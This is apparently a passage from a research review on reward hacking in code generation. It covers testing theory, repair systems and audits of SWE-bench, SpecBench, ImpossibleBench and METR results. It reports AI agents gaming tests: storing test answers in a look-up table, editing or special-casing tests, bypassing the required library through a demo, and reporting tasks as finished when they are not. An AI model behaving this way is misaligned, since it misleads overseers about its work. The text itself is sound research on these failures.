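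### Is under-investment inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a much stronger claim, that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

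1. The quality of an output has $N \geq 2$ dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only $K < N$ dimensions. This applies to reward models, human ratings and rule-based checks alike.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. With $T$ tools, the number of quality dimensions is at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact.

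The under-investment result uses the first four axioms and an additional assumption about behaviour. The agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. If the designer gives quality $i$ the weight $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it the weight $r_i$, the agent's weight is

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

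Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, drives the agent. Unchecked qualities lose weight relative to checked ones, so the agent moves effort away from them. With $w = r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the effort example has weights of 1 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$. The agent chooses (8, 2), and the true value falls from 4.47 to 4.24.

Wang and Huang's conclusion depends on the axioms, which they describe as undeniable, and also on their model's assumption that effort on one quality does nothing for another. If $x$ cannot exceed $y$, the same agent chooses (5, 5) and there is no loss, although the first four axioms still hold. Wang and Huang reply that correlation between qualities weakens the distortion but removes it only if the correlation is perfect. This example contradicts that claim, because there is no loss even though $y$ can vary while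 $x$ stays the same.

The model also assumes that more effort on a checked quality always increases the reward. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, further effort on passing the tests earns nothing once a program reliably passes them, so the agent can use the rest of its effort budget for readability or security without lowering its reward. The budget is therefore most likely to matter on tasks that are hard for the agent to pass honestly. Even in the basic model, the loss occurs only if the designer wants some effort spent on the unchecked qualities. If those qualities matter so little that the best allocation ignores them, the agent's allocation can be identical to the designer's.

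Axiom 2 is easy to accept for a test suite, which leaves some inputs untried, but Wang and Huang also apply it to evaluators that judge a whole piece of work. They argue that a single score is one-dimensional and so must lose almost all information about the other dimensions. This confuses the number of outputs with what the output depends on. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. For example, the sum $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ is one number that depends on both $x$ and $y$, and rewarding it leads to the best split.

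#### Do more tools make it worse?

The fifth axiom covers agents that use tools. Each pair of interacting tools adds something that can go wrong, such as one passing its output to the other in the wrong form, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang assume that checking each quality uses at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget, and that the budget grows more slowly than the number of qualities. The share of qualities that can be checked therefore falls towards zero as tools are added. Suppose all pairs interact and a team can check five qualities per tool. With 10 tools there are at least 55 qualities, and the team can check 50 of them. With 100 tools there are at least 5,050, and the team can check 500, or about 10%.

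This part of the argument follows from its assumptions, but those may fail. Many tools in a large collection may never interact, so $\alpha$ could shrink as the collection grows. One check can also cover many interactions. For example, a test that compares the final state of a database with the intended one can catch an error from any pair of tools that leaves a wrong record. The percentage covered also depends on how the analyst divides quality into dimensions, which Wang and Huang accept is subjective.

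Their proof of under-investment does not establish their further conclusion that distortion grows as coverage falls, which can be false in their own model. With many equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and still with $r = w$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is about 5.7% of the best achievable value when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, 3.5% when it covers a tenth and only 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. When almost nothing is checked, almost every quality has the same reduced weight, so their relative weights are nearly right, and with no checks at all there is no distortion.

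An agent driven only by the evaluation ($\lambda = 1$, a value that the model excludes) would spend everything on the checked qualities, and checking a tenth of all the qualities would yield only 32% of the best value. For $\lambda$ just below 1, the loss grows over most of the range before it shrinks again. The prediction about tools therefore depends heavily on how much of an agent's good behaviour comes from something other than the score.

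### What the theorems leave to experiment

None of these results depends on the reward being learned. Skalse and colleagues compare any two reward functions, and the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has perfect information about the attributes in its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies its theorems to objectives written in code and to learned ones, and its examples include a count of passed unit tests. Computing an incomplete objective more accurately therefore does not remove the loss caused by what it omits.

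The theorems do not show that every omission causes a loss, or how large the loss will be for a real model. The loss depends largely on how far optimisation goes. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. They also argue that random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and that limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. In the effort example, which is a milder case, a worker who starts at (1, 9) does as well as possible by stopping at (5, 5). But no theorem identifies the best stopping point for a language model in training.

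Experiments also have to establish whether improving the checked qualities makes the unchecked ones worse. A coding model might write clearer code as it learns to pass more tests, or it might learn to pass them by special-casing the inputs. Wang and Huang propose to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They also suggest giving the same base model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. If those qualities do not get worse, either the tools do not create the predicted gaps or something other than the score keeps the agent's work good.

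## Tests on a finite set of inputs

The merge verifier in the running example accepted wrong outputs because it checked only their order and length. Suppose a tester replaces it with twenty tests, each with a pair of lists and the one correct merged list. This verifier makes no mistakes on the inputs it tests. But a program could pass all twenty tests by storing those pairs and their answers in a table and returning an empty list for any other input. If the inputs are always a sorted list of three digits and a sorted list of two, there are 12,100 possible pairs, and the program is right on 20 of them, or about 0.17%.

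Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that if tests leave out even one possible input, infinitely many programs give the right output on every tested input and a wrong output somewhere else. For merging, one such program is a correct program with an added line that returns [1] for an untested pair of non-empty lists. Others return [2], [3] and so on for that pair. More tests rule out particular wrong programs, but infinitely many remain until the tests cover every input, which is impossible for lists of unlimited length.

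### Why testing works for human programmers

Programmers try to write the intended program and usually come close, so the programs that fit a set of tests are not all equally likely. If they were, Weyuker's argument would make testing nearly useless. This assumption about programmers is called the competent programmer hypothesis and goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward. A typical mistake in a merge program is to stop when one list runs out, without copying the rest of the other. For [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], the faulty program returns [1, 2, 3, 3] and loses the 5. Every test except the one with two empty lists exposes this mistake, so a few tests are enough to catch it.

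Gilles Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre made such assumptions explicit in *Software Testing Based on Formal Specifications* (1991). In their theory, a finite test set $T$ supports a conclusion about a program $P$ only together with a set of hypotheses $H$ about that program:

$$P \text{ satisfies } H \;\text{ and }\; P \text{ passes } T \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ is correct.}$$

They used two main kinds of hypothesis. With a *uniformity* hypothesis, they divided the inputs into groups and assumed that a program that is correct on one input in a group is correct on all of them. With a *regularity* hypothesis, they assumed that a program that is correct on all inputs up to a certain size is also correct on larger ones.

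Both hypotheses make sense for an ordinary merge program. Suppose the program only compares and copies elements, so its behaviour depends only on their relative order. If all five elements are different, a sorted list of three and a sorted list of two can interleave in only ten ways. Ten tests, one for each, then establish that the program is right on every such pair, however large the numbers. Equal elements need a few more tests, and a regularity hypothesis extends the conclusion to longer lists.

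The look-up program violates both hypotheses. It can be right on [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5] but wrong on [1, 3, 3] and [2, 6], which interleave in the same way. An optimiser that searches for passing programs can still select such a program, because the hypotheses describe how people write merge programs and are not part of the score.

Passing the tests is also weaker evidence when a search has selected a program for passing them. Suppose 80% of the programs that a competent programmer writes are correct, and 1% of the wrong ones pass the tests. A program that passes then has about a 99.8% chance of being correct. Now suppose a search generates candidates, and one in a million is correct while one in a thousand is wrong but passes. A candidate that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being correct, even though the tests reject about 99.9% of the wrong programs, compared with 99% in the first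 case.

Language models fall somewhere between these two cases. They have learned from a great deal of human code, so much of what they write resembles a competent programmer's work. But reinforcement learning, repeated sampling and automated search then select for whatever code passes the tests. How far the hypotheses still hold for a given model has to be measured.

### What a program can be inferred from

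In *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference* (1983), Weyuker proposed judging a test set by the program that a person or procedure infers from its inputs and correct outputs alone. The test set is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both the program under test and its specification.

Whether a test set is adequate therefore depends on who or what infers the program from it. Given twenty correct merges, a person would probably guess that the program merges sorted lists, so the examples are adequate for that person. They are inadequate for a procedure that builds the simplest possible table, because it would infer the look-up program.

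Training against tests produces a program, or a model that writes programs, from examples. A designer who considers a test suite thorough is usually imagining what a person would infer from it, but the suite's adequacy depends on what the optimiser produces, given its starting point, search method and budget. A suite that was adequate for one model may become inadequate after more training, or when a search program selects from thousands of the model's attempts.

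### Wrong patches from automated program repair

Researchers on automated program repair ran into this problem well before language models could write useful code. GenProg, the system that "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, generated variants of a faulty C program, ran the tests on each, and continued from the variants that did best until one passed every test. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs at a cost of $8 each. According to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*, an entry in a competition for evolutionary computing, the study covered 8 open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 test cases.

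In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and judged separately whether the patch was correct. GenProg had produced correct patches for only 2 of the 105 defects.

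Overfitting to the test inputs explains only part of the fall from 55 to 2, namely the patches that actually passed the tests and were still wrong. Most of the reported patches failed even on the inputs in the test suite, but errors in the evaluation software hid this. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these errors. Several test scripts relied on weak signs that the output was right, and the PHP experiments used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results. These are faults in how the verifier observed and compared results.

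Most of the accepted patches were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality, according to the paper's supplementary material. Deleting the code that crashes stops the crash, and the patch can still pass if no test checks what that code did. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many plausible patches as the three earlier systems, and more correct ones.

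Wu and colleagues summarise two later findings that fit the calculation about searches. Fan Long and Martin Rinard counted the candidate patches available to two other repair systems, SPR and Prophet, and found that wrong patches that pass the tests outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving a system more patches to search could also reduce the number of correct repairs, because the system was more likely to reach a wrong patch that passed the tests first and stop there.

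Edward Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to guide automated program repair and an independent set to evaluate the patches. For the small programs they studied, stronger guiding tests produced patches that did better on the independent tests. They also found overfitting in patches by novice human programmers, so the competent programmer hypothesis may not hold for people either.

### How often benchmark tests accept wrong code

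Early programming benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of short exercises with a few tests each. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval, one of the best-known benchmarks, about 80 times as many tests. Some code that had passed the original tests failed the larger set. Many benchmarks have since moved from exercises to repairs in real software. Their test suites are usually much larger, but the programs also have much more behaviour to check.

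SWE-bench, the most widely used of these, takes its tasks from past issues in open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. An agent receives an issue's description and the code as it was at the time, and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers submitted with their own fix. Developers write such tests to confirm that their own patch works, and have no reason to anticipate every wrong patch somebody else might write.

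According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed, and these may not cover everything an agent's patch affects. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed. Ma and colleagues, whose own experiment is described later in this section, cite the same study as finding that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. These differences are not necessarily errors, since two correct patches can treat an unspecified case differently.

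Other audits write new tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passing. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method, in which a language model first wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. The model then wrote wrong patches that still passed and added tests to reject them, a variation on mutation testing. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

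The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The large difference shows that an audit's result depends heavily on how thorough the audit is, so a low rejection rate may only mean that the audit was weak.

In one *SWE-ABS* example, from the web framework Django, the task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other types. They failed a new test in which the password was not text. The developers' fix converts the password, but the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, does not require this, so it is debatable whether the patches were wrong or just less careful. *SWE-ABS* also reports that, of 100 rejected patches examined by hand, 47 had errors in their main logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that missed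 edge cases.

The figure is higher in *SWE-Proof* (2026), which reports that new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. It calculates this as the difference between two pass rates, so the figure may be a percentage of all tasks rather than of passing patches. In its audit, a new test counted if the agent's patch failed it and the developers' patch passed it. This measures disagreement with the developers' patch, so it could also count some legitimate differences as errors.

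#### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

A training team may care more about how many of its tasks can reward a wrong answer than about how many past answers were wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) estimated the number of such tasks by asking Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests while changing what the program does. The model had up to three rounds of attempts on each task, and later rounds used the logs of earlier failures. At least one such patch passed in 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (reported as 28.5%). With a single round, the number was 9. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a single attempt succeeded in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

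The 28.5% figure comes from 49 tasks in only 2 of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects, Django and Astropy, so it does not establish the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, the statistical uncertainty would run from about 18% to 42%. Rajan regards the figure as a minimum because a better attacker might break more tasks. This is a fair point about the tasks in the sample, but running the tests proves only that a patch passes, and the judgement that the patch is wrong relies largely on the model that wrote it.

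Rajan also compared the results of 134 systems on the two groups of tasks. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the systems passed 14.1 percentage points more often on those with weak tests. One would expect this if weak tests inflate scores, but the reported range (11.8 to 16.5 points) is misleadingly precise because all 134 systems faced the same 14 tasks with weak tests and 35 with stronger ones. If the tasks with weak tests happened to be easier in a way that the human ratings missed, nearly every system would do better on them. Accounting for the ratings had already reduced the difference from 25.6 points to 14.1.

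#### Tests that are too strict

Adding tests can create the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that new tests in 53 of them required details specific to the developers' patch. It corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives a safer figure of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the correct solution. Another language model, used as a judge, had approved many such tests because it reasoned about what they were supposed to check without running them.

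Existing tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used language-model judges to look for tests that require something the task description never mentions, then examined failed patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the judges had flagged, 90% of 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests of the requested change and passed the regression tests, which check that existing features still work. On tasks neither judge had flagged, 51% of 812 failing patches did so. Overly strict tests would produce this pattern, but a patch that does not solve the issue can fail in the same way.

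Reports that a benchmark is "broken" do not measure how often it accepts wrong code, because a test can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, but the faults in those tasks included requirements missing from the instructions and instructions that contradicted the tests. Some of the tests do check too little. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, the benchmark's written requirements frequently include implementation details that no test checks.

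A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried their method on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best agent solved only 45.9% of all tasks. Scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### SpecBench and tests that combine features

All these audits examine patches after the fact, and most of the agents that wrote them never saw the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied what happens when an agent can run some of the tests and work towards passing them. The benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has three parts:

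- A written specification describes everything the program must do and warns that people will use its features in combination.
- The visible tests, 59 per task on average, mostly check one feature at a time.
- The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, check combinations of the same features, and the agent never sees them.

For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables and group results. A held-out test might use a single query that does all three. The held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap of a program $c$ as

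$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c),$$

where $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of held-out tests.

The experiments used three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and chose which version to continue from. Across around 2,000 runs, nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied much more. Claude Code, for example, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores, depending on the search method.

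The gap grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for tasks with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size (28 in the paper's abstract). Size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

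#### A compiler that was a look-up table

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler and produced an almost exact equivalent of the merge program that looks up its answers. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

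Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests. This search is a practical example of the optimiser in Weyuker's adequacy problem. It settled on a table, although most engineers given the same specification and 46 visible tests would write a compiler.

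Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped results could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. The agent had fixed one test after another without building the shared parts that the features needed.

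#### What the gap measures

The name "reward hacking gap" is somewhat too strong, because a positive gap can arise without any fitting to the visible tests. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, and failures are independent. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time, while a test that needs four features passes about 81% of the time. The gap is 14 points because the second kind of test is harder. This effect cannot explain a look-up table, or most of a 65-point gap in a program with a perfect visible score, but it may explain part of the average gap. A program whose features only fail when used together still counts as specification gaming, because specification gaming doesn't require an intention to cheat, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

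Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked visible tests that required it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. On those tasks, combining the features may have been too difficult for the agents.

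More search did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often grew worse as the search went on. An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found a similar result for programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could see how fast their code ran in isolation, while a hidden evaluation measured its speed within a full training job. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

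Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, though none had a gap of zero. Newer models may therefore do better on tasks of these sizes, but people will probably also give them larger tasks.

#### Inputs that nobody thought to test

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in 186,000 lines of Rust under human supervision. Its developers had relied on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed all of it. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

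Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture suite thoroughly checks that valid programs produce the right results, but it includes no invalid ones. In the terms of Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, no uniformity hypothesis could sensibly connect the two groups. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, so the overall score overstates how well the compiler handled unfamiliar inputs.

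### Building to the test

An agent can also pass every test honestly and still not deliver what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working web data table written with the React framework and told it to rebuild the table for another framework, Angular. The instructions required a reusable library and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo. A set of 222 tests operated the finished table in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demo application.

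There were 18 runs, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests and see each one's name and whether it passed, but not the test code. Half of these twelve runs included a warning to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal.

In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. Of the twelve agents with access, eleven ran the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven runs, at least one of the table's main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo, and the library's version was unused or did not exist. In one run, the agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and reported that it had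 finished the task. The twelfth agent never ran the tests, built a proper library, and passed 161.

To confirm that the library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of it with code that does nothing. In a GPT-5.5 run, the table still passed all 29 column-resizing tests. In a Claude run that had properly connected the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, including the two with the warning. Claude did so in two of its six, both without the warning. Three runs per model and condition are enough to show that the behaviour occurs, but too few to show how common it is. Even in the four Claude runs that kept a working library, the agent wrote no tests of its own and left out the file needed to publish the library, although it had written tests and included that file in every run without access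 to the tests.

Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking. Their reason is that a correct library passes all 222 tests and the agents could not read the test code. That establishes only that the tests are a complete oracle, which accepts all correct work. They are also unsound, since they accept a demo with no library behind it. Whether the result counts as specification gaming depends on whether the tests were a stated objective, which is debatable because the instructions named the library as the goal. The agents nevertheless treated a perfect test score as the signal to stop. Testing the table on more inputs would not have revealed the missing library, because every such test would have run on the same demo.

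## Checks that see only part of the behaviour

The errors a check can catch depend on what it observes on each input as well as which inputs it uses. The data-table tests, for example, observed only the demo application.

### Partial oracles

Weyuker's 1982 paper on non-testable programs also introduced the partial oracle, which can recognise some wrong results without knowing the right one. If a program reports a large company's total assets as $300, an accountant can reject the figure without adding anything up. A more plausible figure could pass this check and still be wrong by millions. The formal definition by Barr and colleagues uses "partial" in a different sense.

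Another of Weyuker's examples is the sine of 42°. A tester who has no table to hand may still remember that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is about 0.7071. The sine increases between 0° and 90°, so sin 42° must lie between those two values. The curve also bends downwards, so it stays above the straight line that joins the two known points. This raises the lower bound to

$$0.5 + \tfrac{12}{15}\,(0.7071 - 0.5) \approx 0.6657.$$

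The true value is about 0.6691. The extra reasoning rules out an answer of 0.60, which the first pair of bounds allowed, but a program that returns 0.70 still passes.

Howden, in *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles* (2008), distinguishes two kinds of oracle that leave some outputs undecided:

- A *necessity oracle* checks a property that every correct output has. It returns "invalid" if the property is missing and "unknown" otherwise.
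- A *sufficiency oracle* checks a condition that only correct outputs meet. It returns "valid" if the output meets the condition and "unknown" otherwise.

Howden calls both kinds incomplete. This is not the technical sense in which an incomplete oracle rejects some correct behaviour.

Howden's example is a program that merges two sorted files. The necessity oracle checks that the output is as long as the two inputs together. For [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], it returns "invalid" for [1, 2, 3, 3] and "unknown" for both the correct merge and a list of five zeros. The sufficiency oracle returns "valid" if one input is empty and the output equals the other. It confirms [2, 5] as the merge of [] and [2, 5], but returns "unknown" for any merge of two non-empty lists. It also returns "unknown" for [2, 6] as the merge of [] and [2, 5], although that output is obviously wrong.

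A hybrid oracle combines the two. It returns "valid" if the sufficiency condition holds, "invalid" if the length is wrong, and "unknown" otherwise. Howden shows that the order of the two checks doesn't matter as long as they never contradict each other. The hybrid still returns "unknown" for [2, 6] and for the five zeros.

Even a limited check can find real faults. Howden tested a program that reads transactions sorted by account and reports a total for each account with financial transactions. In some cases the program missed the end of an account and added its total to the next one. The check exposed this fault by comparing the number of totals with the number of accounts that should have one, and finding too few totals. Howden found this simpler, cheaper and more effective than writing a second program to compare with the first. But the check ignores the amounts, so a program that reported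 the right number of totals, all of them zero, would pass.

### Turning "unknown" into a reward

Because a reward must be a number, the designer of a verifier has to choose how to handle a response the verifier leaves undecided. The designer can score it as a pass, score it as a failure, or abstain, which means leaving the response out of the group.

Suppose a model gives eight answers when asked to merge [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5]. Three are right, three are wrong but have five elements, and two have the wrong number of elements. The length check returns "unknown" for six answers and "invalid" for two.

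If "unknown" counts as a pass, GRPO gives each of the six undecided answers an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the two invalid answers about −1.73. Training then encourages the three undetected errors as much as the three correct merges. If "unknown" counts as a failure, all eight answers get 0 and the model learns nothing. Abstaining leaves only the two invalid answers, which have equal rewards, so the model learns nothing in that case either.

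A reward of 0.5 for "unknown" does not help. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0 and 0.5 produce almost the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

| "Unknown" treated as | Necessity oracle | Sufficiency oracle |
|---|---|---|
| a pass | rewards every undetected error | every response gets 1, so the model learns nothing |
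| a failure | every response gets 0, so the model learns nothing | rejects every correct answer it cannot confirm |
| an abstention | only zeros remain, so the model learns nothing | only ones remain, so the model learns nothing |

With this algorithm, a designer who has only a necessity oracle must therefore accept by default or get no training signal. Most test suites for code accept by default. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers instead usually reject answers they cannot match to the key, which helps to explain their false rejections.

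Treating "unknown" as a failure stops a sufficiency oracle from accepting errors, but the model may still learn the wrong behaviour. Howden's sufficiency oracle can reward a merge only when one of the two lists is empty. A model that joins the lists end to end gets every available reward, but its output is wrong for most other pairs.

Abstaining becomes useful when the oracle can return both "valid" and "invalid" for the same prompt. For [] and [2, 5], the hybrid oracle would reward [2, 5], penalise answers of the wrong length and ignore [2, 6], so no response gets a wrong reward. However, the model learns mainly from prompts that are easy to check, and nothing directly discourages errors that the oracle cannot detect.

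The better choice also depends on what share of the undecided responses are correct. If 95% are, rewarding them all as passes is wrong for 5% of them at the start of training, though that share may grow.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

A patch to real software must almost always pass the tests to be accepted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how far passing is from guaranteeing acceptance.

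In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its code passed all of the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

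Apart from faults in the main function, these problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. This is consistent with the tests revealing little about documentation or style, but four passing submissions are too few to establish it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study of 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the patches' pass rates on the benchmark's tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly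 half of the passing patches.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error for the 24-point difference does not include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the difference is 35 points.

Some of the maintainers' objections concerned faults that better tests could have caught, such as failing to solve the issue or breaking other code. Others concerned code quality, which tests of the program's output cannot measure. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them.

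The choice of check also greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it means satisfying a maintainer. Both figures rely on extrapolation because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

Neither study shows that training on tests made the unchecked qualities worse. In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference fell to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release. The agents had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest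 model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### A pass signal does not show how the pass came about

Tests can also miss what a program or an agent does along the way. The harness, the software that runs the tests, often reports only whether each test passed. If it reports that a merge program passed all twenty, the program may have merged the lists, but it would get the same reward if it had found the expected answers on the disk, changed the tests, or written the report itself.

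#### Tasks with no honest way to pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) exposed such shortcuts by making it impossible to pass honestly. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contain a contradiction, such as expecting two different results from the same call. The agents could read and edit the tests and had several attempts, with feedback on failures. They were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

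These tests are meant to reject all correct work, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave different answers to repeated calls, or changed how the language compares values. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

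Changes to the agents' situation made a large difference:

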